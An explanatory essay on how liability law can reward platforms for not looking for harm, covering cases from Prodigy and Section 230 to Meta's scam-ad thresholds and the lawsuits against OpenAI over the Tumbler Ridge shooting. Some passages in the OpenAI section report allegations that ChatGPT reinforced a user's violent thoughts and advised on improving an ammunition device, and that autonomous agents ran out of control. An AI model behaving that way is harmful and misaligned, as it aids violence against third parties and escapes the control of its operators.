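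Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court ruled that moderating posts could make a platform liable for them. A user of Prodigy's finance message board had accused a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy wanted to offer a family-friendly service, so it screened posts with software and had "Board Leaders" remove those that broke its guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. The court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher. According to Quartz (2026), Prodigy became liable for every message it failed to catch, while CompuServe, which had not tried to moderate, had defeated a similar claim. Prodigy received 60,000 posts a day, too many to read. The digital-rights group EFF writes that Prodigy could have avoided liability only by giving up moderation and becoming a "blind host".

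The moderator's dilemma arises when moderating posts makes a service liable for the libel it misses. Suppose that 60 of a service's 60,000 daily posts are libelous, and that each costs the service $1,000 on average if it is liable. If its moderators catch 90% of them, the service still pays $6,000 a day for the six they miss, on top of the moderators' wages. If it has no moderators, it pays nothing until someone complains, and perhaps nothing after that if it then removes the post.

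Prodigy had a stronger reason to stay ignorant than the chatbot company in the economic models. That company was harmed by what it found, whereas Prodigy was harmed because it had looked at all.

Congress responded to the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. One of its sponsors, Representative Chris Cox, called the ruling "backward". Under Section 230, no online service is treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law also protects a service that restricts, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. In the example, the $6,000 bill disappears, and moderation costs only the moderators' wages. There is little evidence of how many services would have stopped moderating, because the ruling came from a single state trial court and Congress overrode it within a year.

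### What immunity does to the reasons for looking

Section 230 solved the dilemma by removing almost all liability for users' posts, whether or not a service reviews them. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for merchandise praising the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many angry and threatening calls. He complained to AOL, which took posts down, but new ones kept appearing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his lawsuit even though AOL knew about the problem. The court feared that services with millions of users would otherwise severely restrict what people could post.

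A platform with this protection has no legal reason to avoid finding a libelous post, because finding one doesn't make it liable. But it also isn't liable if it never looks, or if it finds the post and leaves it up. If the chatbot company had complete immunity, testing would cost it at least $0.2 million, and it would pay nothing if it didn't test. It would have no need for strategic ignorance, but it still wouldn't test unless it feared losing customers or cared about the harm for its own sake.

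The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property, and it protects a platform only for content that other people created. Backpage, a classified advertising site, carried advertisements for sex trafficking and often edited them to hide what was being sold. Courts at first shielded Backpage, but later rulings held that rewriting the advertisements made it a creator of them. This risk is much narrower than Prodigy's because a platform can still remove posts without losing its immunity.

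Inserra argues that weakening Section 230 would make platforms remove much lawful speech, such as satire or academic discussion, because it resembles unlawful speech. This is likely, and it is the same problem as banks reporting too many harmless transactions. Inserra also values Section 230 because it ends lawsuits cheaply. A motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while fully litigating a case can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

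Early dismissal also ends a case before discovery, the stage at which plaintiffs get to read a company's internal documents. Inserra does not discuss this effect. Without those documents, the people a platform harmed may never learn that it decided not to study the danger.

Plaintiffs have recently got past this barrier by suing over the design of social media platforms as defective products, rather than over particular posts. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports the companies' response that features such as age verification and parental controls are about content, so Section 230 still protects them. In August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal in a case brought by state attorneys general and let the trial go ahead, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates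 Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026). The privacy group EPIC considers this a major decision because a company that loses an early Section 230 argument can no longer delay discovery by appealing immediately.

### Copyright

Copyright law gives platforms a conditional safe harbor rather than broad immunity. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a platform that hosts users' material must remove infringing items when the copyright owner sends a notice, and must have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. It also loses the safe harbor if it knows of infringing material and leaves it up. The Act does not require platforms to monitor for infringement.

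The media company Viacom tested these conditions by suing YouTube for $1 billion. Surveys by YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material, though material used with the owner's permission does not infringe. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that general awareness of infringement, however widespread, was not enough to lose the safe harbor. YouTube had to know about specific clips. Willful blindness could count as knowledge, but only if a platform had deliberately avoided learning about specific infringements. Failing to monitor was not enough, because the Act says that platforms need not monitor. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again the next year, and the companies settled in 2014.

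The decision leaves room for a platform to commission a survey of roughly how much of its content breaks the law and still keep its protection from liability, as long as nobody follows up on individual clips to learn which ones do.

In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), knowledge of individual offenders was also not enough to make a company liable. Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) reports that a monitoring company working for record labels sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices in about two years, each identifying a subscriber's connection allegedly used for piracy. Cox had already lost the safe harbor because it had no reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers, and a jury ordered it to pay $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict, holding that a company is liable for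 contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had gone too far. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) quotes Sotomayor's warning that providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to keep following the DMCA. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to follow it anyway for extra protection.

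After *Cox*, a provider can read every notice without fear of liability, so it has less reason to avoid knowing about infringement, but also less reason to act on what it reads. Copyright law has therefore moved closer to Section 230 for this kind of liability. A separate doctrine, vicarious liability, still applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and could have stopped it, even if the company did not know about it. Cox escaped vicarious liability because it charged a flat monthly fee and so earned nothing extra from piracy. An AI company that charged for each infringing image might not escape it.

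### Child abuse material

US law has a separate rule for child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online service that has actual knowledge of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse. The section does not require services to search for it. A company that never scans its users' photos therefore has almost nothing to report, whereas one that scans them must report whatever it finds or face fines.

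The center received more than 30 million reports from Meta's services in 2023 and 267 from Apple. Most of the gap probably reflects how hard each company looked. Some of it comes from the products, because Facebook and Instagram are built for sharing and Apple mostly offers private messages and storage. The number of reports also overstates the number of distinct images, since many people share the same ones. But WhatsApp, Meta's private messaging service with end-to-end encryption, made about 1.4 million reports by itself.

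In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos against a database of known abuse images as users uploaded them to iCloud. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could make Apple search for other things, such as political material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Victims have since sued. In one complaint, filed in California in December 2024, the plaintiffs argue that Apple should have used the system it had designed, and seek more than $1.2 billion for a proposed class of 2,680 people. Apple says it is working to fight these crimes without compromising its users' security and privacy.

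The objection to scanning was serious, so the Apple case is not clear evidence of strategic ignorance. Congress also had a reason not to require searches. If it did, courts might treat companies as government agents, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches could then keep the evidence out of criminal trials. Even so, a company deciding whether to scan will know that its legal duties begin when it finds the material.

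### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to protect companies that look for illegal content without excusing them from acting on it. Under Article 6, a service that hosts users' content is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, if it acts quickly once it does know. By itself, this rule would reward ignorance, much as *Cubby* did. Under Article 7, therefore, a service does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence. Article 8 bars any general obligation to monitor users' posts.

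Article 7 gives weaker protection than Section 230, because a European platform that searches for illegal posts must still deal with any it finds. A company that could afford to scan its posts but not to review the results would still have a reason not to scan. Article 16 limits how long it can remain ignorant, because a sufficiently precise complaint can give a platform actual knowledge of an illegal post.

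| Rule | If the platform never looked | If it found illegal material and did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* | Not liable until someone complained | Liable, along with everything its moderators missed |
| Section 230 | Not liable | Not liable |
| US copyright safe harbor | Protected | Loses the safe harbor, but after *Cox* may not be liable anyway |
| US law on reporting child abuse material | Nothing to report | Faces fines for not reporting |
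| EU Digital Services Act | Not liable | May be liable under national law |

Under every rule in the table, a platform that never looked for problems does at least as well as one that looked and did nothing. The EU goes further only for platforms with at least 45 million EU users, which must assess the risks their services create and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide revenue.

### Meta's research on teenagers

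In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Meta's researchers had found Instagram harmful to many teenage girls. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then emailed two senior executives, Sheryl Sandberg and Nick Clegg, suggesting that the company might do less research of this kind and noting that Apple did not seem to study such things. The email emerged from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, and 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* credits The Verge with spotting it. AppleInsider objected that a public social network is very different from a private messaging service, so Apple may have had less to study.

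The email is unusually direct evidence of the incentive not to detect risk, though the threat was bad publicity rather than liability. Meta's rivals may have been doing just as much harm, but Meta had research that newspapers could quote. The email only made a suggestion, however, and Meta continued to study teenagers.

Its lawyers were watching that research by late 2022, after families and others had begun suing. The District of Columbia ruling described earlier, which removed the lawyers' usual privilege under the exception for crime and fraud, concerned four documents from November 2022 to July 2023. The order in Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes what they contained:

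- In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it.
- Another discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation that researchers had planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

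Blocking a study is strategic ignorance, because the company never learns what the study would have found. Removing a finding from a report is concealment, because someone at the company already knows it. Keeping a finding from executives falls between the two, because the company's researchers know it but the people who could order a change may not.

Judge Yvonne Williams found only probable cause, and she noted in a footnote to the order that the court was not being asked to decide whether Meta had acted on the advice for an improper purpose. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law. If true, this rules out the most serious kind of concealment, but not the possibility that the lawyers stopped some studies before they began.

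Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused Meta of using "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the communications. The ruling stood after the District's appeals court declined to intervene that July.

Federal rulings in California went the other way. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge overseeing discovery there said the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. Another order, which became public in June, concerned a slide deck that Meta's in-house lawyers had urged the company to alter. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang kept the lawyers' messages private but made Meta hand over the original slides, according to *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*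 (Daily Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs can therefore see what changed without seeing the lawyers' advice.

Privilege also has limits that do not depend on fraud. In August 2026 Meta tried to keep a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying about lawyers' involvement in research on its virtual reality products. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused a broad ban, saying that privilege would not cover advice from "a lawyer with a business hat on". She also doubted that the testimony was relevant.

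Courts have disagreed about whether they can read the lawyers' advice, and none has decided that Meta suppressed research to avoid liability. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that recently unredacted documents show Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. This also suggests reluctance to investigate, but companies turn down research proposals for many reasons, and Meta has done more research on its users than a company determined to know nothing would have done.

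### Children under 13

The evidence about children under 13 fits strategic ignorance better. Meta bars them, and the children's privacy law COPPA imposes duties on a company that actually knows a user is that young. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned to Meta as a safety contractor from 2019 to 2021, testified in August 2026 that Instagram's attitude was "don't ask, don't tell". In his own research, he had found tens of thousands of children under 13 on the platform. According to Béjar, Meta's technology could have flagged potentially millions more (Euronews, 2026).

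Béjar also told the jury that Meta had some of the world's most sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts but "no goals, no metrics" for finding children (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). That is suspicious by the tests in the opening section, because a company that can detect fake accounts can't easily claim that it is unable to detect children. Still, age is in some ways harder to judge than fakery, since a 12-year-old and a 13-year-old behave much alike. Meta rejected the states' claims and says that it works to find and remove young children. Before the trial, the court found in an order in *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2026) that whether Meta had to comply with COPPA was a disputed question of fact.

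Meta settled with most of the states on August 26, in the trial's second week, so the jury never decided the case. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety measures, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026), though the Associated Press put the total at up to $18 billion. The deal, which needed a court's approval, included a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). New Mexico did not take part because it had already won its own case. A jury there set a penalty of $375 million in March, and in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In Los Angeles, a woman who said she had become addicted to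 social media as a child won $6 million from Meta and Google, according to The Journal.

The settlement is worth about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue, large enough for other companies to study, and they could draw opposite lessons from it. New Mexico had argued that Meta concealed what it knew, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safest if it has no findings to conceal. But the states also used Béjar's testimony that Meta hadn't tried to find children, and that kind of evidence would have hurt a company that had done no research at all.

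### Scam advertising and the 95% threshold

Meta's advertising documents show that the company measured a danger in detail and then limited its response. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described them in November 2025, in the first of several articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud.

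Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. Below that level, Meta charges likely scammers more to win its ad auctions, a practice that internal documents call "penalty bids".

Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's advertisers have a fraud score of 80%, and that the scores are accurate. About 800 of them are committing fraud, but the platform bans none because it requires a score of 95%. If each spends $5,000 a month, the platform collects $5 million a month from the group, about $4 million of it from fraudsters. Investigating all of them at $50 apiece would cost $50,000, or 1% of what they spend in a month. If the platform doesn't investigate, it can truthfully say that it has not established that any of these advertisers in particular is a fraudster.

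A threshold like this lets a firm detect a risk without having to act on it. The firm's rule defines a violation as a score above 95%, so an advertiser who scores 80% is only a suspect. A chatbot company could do the same by sending its reviewers only the conversations that its classifier scores above 95% for danger. An unconfirmed score may or may not count as legal knowledge, but the firm has clearly learned enough to investigate.

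A high threshold can be right if mistakes are very costly. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm done by leaving a fraudster alone, and W the harm done by banning an honest business. Banning is better than doing nothing if

p × H > (1 − p) × W

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when W is 19 times H, so the rule makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser is about 19 times as bad as leaving one fraudster in business. That may be roughly true for Meta, because it loses revenue from either ban and the scam's victims bear most of H. It seems unlikely for society, because people can lose their savings to these scams, while a wrongly banned business can appeal.

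The penalty bids complicate this calculation, because Meta is acting against advertisers below the threshold. Higher prices should drive some scammers away, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that in tests scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly. But Meta also earns more from each scam advertisement it still sells. It used the scores to set prices, which makes it harder to argue that they were too uncertain to justify a closer look.

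Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement could cost. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. According to an earlier document, scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months. If the team had used the full $135 million to block those advertisements, and blocked no honest ones by mistake, it could have removed about 4% of them by value. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

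In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. Large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Fines did not change Meta's calculation. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to the document with the $3.5 billion figure, this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement". Jurors in the Oakland trial saw a similar statement in another Meta document, quoted by The Journal: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine."

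Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He said the $16 billion projection was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no corrected figure. According to Stone, Meta made the estimate to plan its spending against fraud, had cut users' reports of scam advertisements by 58% in 18 months, and had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. If Meta did use the projection to decide how much to spend on safety, punishing it for making the projection could discourage other companies from measuring their own problems.

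### Not asking who the advertisers are

Meta's refusal to check advertisers' identities is closer to strategic ignorance than the threshold is. Most people can buy an advertisement with little more than a name, a birth date and an email address or phone number, and Meta often does not know whether these details are true. A 2022 internal analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Staff believed that checking every advertiser's identity would reduce fraud and that Meta could start doing so in any country within six weeks.

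Meta estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who failed could cost up to 4.8% of its revenue, or nearly $8 billion. The second cost matters more for strategic ignorance because it comes from what Meta would learn. According to the documents, Meta chose a "reactive only" stance and would check all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone disputed that Meta tries to stall regulation, and said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers now bring in 70% of Meta's revenue.

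Meta also tried to influence what regulators would find. In Japan, staff identified the words and celebrity names people used to search its public library of advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the apparent scams. They wrote that they wanted such content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone said that deleting the advertisements also removed them from Meta's platforms, so the cleaner results reflected real removals. But a regulator who used those searches to judge the rest of the platform would have been misled. Japan did not impose the identity checks that Meta had feared.

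Taiwan's regulators told Meta that it would owe $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan's government says that investment scam advertisements have fallen by 96%, although it also built its own system for finding them. In Meta's tests in the places that required verification, scam advertisements immediately dropped by up to 29%. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue because its system showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead.

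## Chatbots that flagged danger: the lawsuits against OpenAI

The states that sued Meta accused it of not trying to find young children on Instagram, whereas dozens of people are suing OpenAI over a danger it did find. Eight months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account and its staff reviewed it. If these lawsuits succeed, other companies might conclude that they should not look for such dangers.

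### The flag, the ban and the attack

OpenAI admitted the basic facts in a February 26 letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the shooter's account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

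On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They also claim that an internal safety team recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled it to protect the company's reputation. The plaintiffs say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. His denial does not address whether the safety team recommended telling the police.

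If the reviewers believed that the user was a credible threat, OpenAI ignored its own staff's conclusion. Otherwise, it reviewed the messages but misjudged them. Neither failure would be strategic ignorance. In a statement, British Columbia's attorney general described the messages as "explicit, flagged threats" (Government of British Columbia, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of them.

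### Forty-one lawsuits

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. An apology is not an admission of legal liability. About a week later, victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco.

Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more lawsuits on September 2 (Bond, for NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On September 21 the province and the local school board sued too, seeking to recover public spending on policing, health care and a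 replacement school, among other things.

OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases. It argues that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools, and that the witnesses and records are in the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California. They also fear that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

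On November 18, OpenAI asked the judge to throw out all 41 lawsuits. It argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). As of December 5, there was no sign of a ruling on this request or on where to hold the trials.

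On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, except for conversations containing advice on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but Corley found the company had not shown that the law covers ChatGPT. The ruling gives other chatbot companies one more reason to store fewer conversations, since the public may read them after a disaster.

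### The therapist's duty to protect

US law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. The plaintiffs rely on an exception that began with a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

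In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who realize, or "should determine", that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect people in such cases, and another 17 that allow it.

The words "should determine" cover constructive knowledge, so a therapist can't escape the duty by missing obvious signs. But a therapist has to listen to the patient to do the job, while a chatbot company can run its service without any employee reading a conversation. *Tarasoff* does not establish whether the company must have someone read them.

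Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that the duty should apply to OpenAI because ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. Lior adds that Poddar had named his victim, whereas people who talk to chatbots about violence often name nobody, so it may be unclear whom the company must protect. But Lior thinks the duty fits AI companies better than therapists in one respect, because the companies have weaker obligations to keep secrets.

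### Promising to look, then doing it badly

Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a person who has no duty to help others can take one on by offering to protect them. That person can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness makes the danger worse or if people relied on the promise. For example, a neighbor who was free to ignore a broken railing may have to pay if he promises to fix it, forgets, and somebody falls.

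British Columbia alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and refer them to the authorities, and then did it carelessly. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a consultant's reading of the complaint, identifies reliance as the untested part of this claim, that is, whether the police or the public acted differently because they expected OpenAI to report threats. OpenAI's statement that it "may refer" imminent threats dates from August 2025, two months after the ban. The province would therefore need to find earlier promises, or argue that people relied on this one during the six months before the attack.

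Like the ruling against Prodigy, this theory puts a company at risk because it tried to detect harm. A company that never promised to detect threats could not break that promise. But the liability comes from the promise, so a cautious company might keep scanning conversations and stop telling the public about it. That would be bad for users, who would know less about who reads their messages, but the company would know as much as before.

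### What would be left if OpenAI had never looked

British Columbia's complaint contains eight claims. The table lists six of them, with a prediction in the right-hand column of how each would fare against a company that had never scanned its users' conversations. No court has decided any of these questions for a chatbot.

| Claim | What the province alleges | If the company had never looked |
|---|---|---|
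| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers saw a credible risk and leaders chose not to report it | Much weaker, because the province would have to show that the company should have known |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned for violent misuse | Would probably fail, because there would have been no ban |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept supplying the service despite what it knew | Would probably fail, because it requires actual knowledge |
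| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI promised to detect and refer threats, and did so carelessly | Would fail unless the company had promised to look |
| Failure to warn users and the public | OpenAI gave no warning of known risks | Largely unaffected, if the company knew of the risks in other ways |
| Negligent design | ChatGPT's design kept users engaged by validating them and did not reliably refuse | Unaffected |

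The first four claims could discourage companies from looking for danger, but the design claim applies whether or not a company looks. One of the April complaints alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute" and later advised her on how to make it work better. If that is true, the conversation would be just as damaging to a company that had never flagged it.

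In practice, the plaintiffs combine the two kinds of claim. The same complaint alleges that OpenAI's leaders had "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence", according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Plaintiffs may not need to prove this knowledge to win a design claim, but it could count against OpenAI with a jury, as a red-team report could.

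OpenAI's request for dismissal could change this balance. Its First Amendment argument, which compares chatbot conversations to books and video games, seems to threaten the design claims most, since a failure to call the police is not a conversation. If Corley accepted that argument but let the duty to warn stand, OpenAI would mostly face claims over danger it had detected but failed to warn about, which would give companies a strong reason not to monitor conversations. If she rejected the duty to warn and let the design claims proceed, companies would have a reason to make chatbots safer, and monitoring would carry much less legal risk.

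### Would companies monitor less?

Lior argues most clearly that liability could discourage monitoring. The Lawfare article on *Tarasoff* warns that too broad a duty "might create a perverse incentive for companies to avoid monitoring entirely". The article for general readers describes companies "reasoning that what they do not know cannot make them liable". The South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon makes a similar point in a column on the case, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (roughly, "OpenAI suspended the gun-violence account but did not report it", 2026). Jeong calls it a paradox that a company that looked bears more responsibility than one that saw nothing.

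Another lawsuit shows how not knowing about a danger can help a company in court. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, allegedly after long conversations with ChatGPT about his weapon. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the resulting lawsuit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI says that shortly after the attack it identified an account linked to him and gave information to the police. It can't use the same defense as easily for Tumbler Ridge, where its staff reviewed the shooter's account months before the attack. But ignorance did not prevent the Florida lawsuit, and the state has also opened a criminal investigation.

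A company that fears punishment for ignoring a flag can stop looking for flags, or it can report more of them. A simplified example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that ten of a chatbot's users are going to carry out attacks next year, and that each attack costs the company $5 million in claims about the chatbot's design. The company can respond in three ways:

- If it never looks, it pays for ten attacks, or $50 million.
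- If it looks, it spots six of the ten attackers in advance. Suppose it reports three of them, and the police stop two. Eight attacks still happen. The three attackers it spotted and did not report cost it $30 million each, because their victims can also sue for failure to warn. The other five attacks cost $5 million each, so the total is $115 million.
- If it reports all six and the police stop four, six attacks happen at $5 million each, and it pays $30 million.

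The company's best choice is to look and report, as long as the scanning, the reviewers and the false alarms cost less than $20 million, and its worst is to look and stay silent. Larger design claims make looking more attractive. If those claims were $20 million per attack, the company would save $80 million by looking and reporting, compared with never looking. Without design claims, never looking would cost it nothing, and Lior's warning would probably come true.

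OpenAI responded to Tumbler Ridge by deciding to report more. O'Leary wrote that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return and would regularly review the thresholds in its automated systems, and nothing in the letter suggests that it planned to monitor users less.

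However, this is only modest evidence against Lior's worry. O'Leary sent the letter two months before the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuit and wrote that the changes to the referral rules had begun months earlier, so these suits can't have caused the rule changes. Canadian ministers were threatening to regulate, and any company in that position would promise to do more. OpenAI had also told the public that it scanned conversations, so people would have noticed if it stopped. A new chatbot company that has never scanned conversations could read about the 41 lawsuits and quietly decide not to start.

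Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that would apply only when software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag. Companies would then not be liable for thousands of false alarms that no one had read. The duty would also be easy to avoid, since a company that employed no reviewers would never have it. Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness as an excuse, but a company that never hired reviewers could easily fall outside the *Global-Tech* test.

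### When the flags become evidence

A company's monitoring can also help plaintiffs who are not suing over a failure to call the police. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by their law firm, Edelson PC, which also represents Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, the complaint alleged that OpenAI's own monitoring system had repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that no meaningful intervention followed. The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death makes a similar claim about 38 flags. In both cases the plaintiffs use the company's classifier as evidence that the danger was visible.

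If OpenAI had never scored the messages, the Raine family could not have cited the flags, but they could still have cited the messages themselves, because a user's family can often get into the user's account. A jury can recognize a teenager's repeated talk of suicide without a classifier. Not scoring messages therefore protects a company less in suicide cases than it might seem to. It protects a company more in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the victims are strangers to the user and may never learn what the user and the chatbot discussed unless the company or a court tells them.

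On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of calling harmful products safe. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and cite whistleblowers to argue that it should have known of the dangers. They further allege that OpenAI collected children's data without taking proper steps to find out which users were children.

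These accusations mostly penalize failing to look for risks. A company that had tested less and never checked ages would be in a worse position, at least if it had also advertised its products as safe. The state suits are therefore a useful counterweight to the duty to warn. But they also draw on what OpenAI has disclosed. The states accuse it of letting autonomous AI agents run out of control, citing its own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa separately challenges how OpenAI tests such agents. A cautious lawyer could conclude from this that a company should test thoroughly, or that it should publish less about the results.

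### What looking costs users

Companies can also face lawsuits for reviewing users' conversations. On September 16, 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about their privacy. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Because the accusation concerns what OpenAI told its users, a company might be able to avoid a similar one by explaining clearly who reads their conversations and why. But a detailed public account of how a company looks for threats also gives plaintiffs a promise to quote in a negligent undertaking claim.

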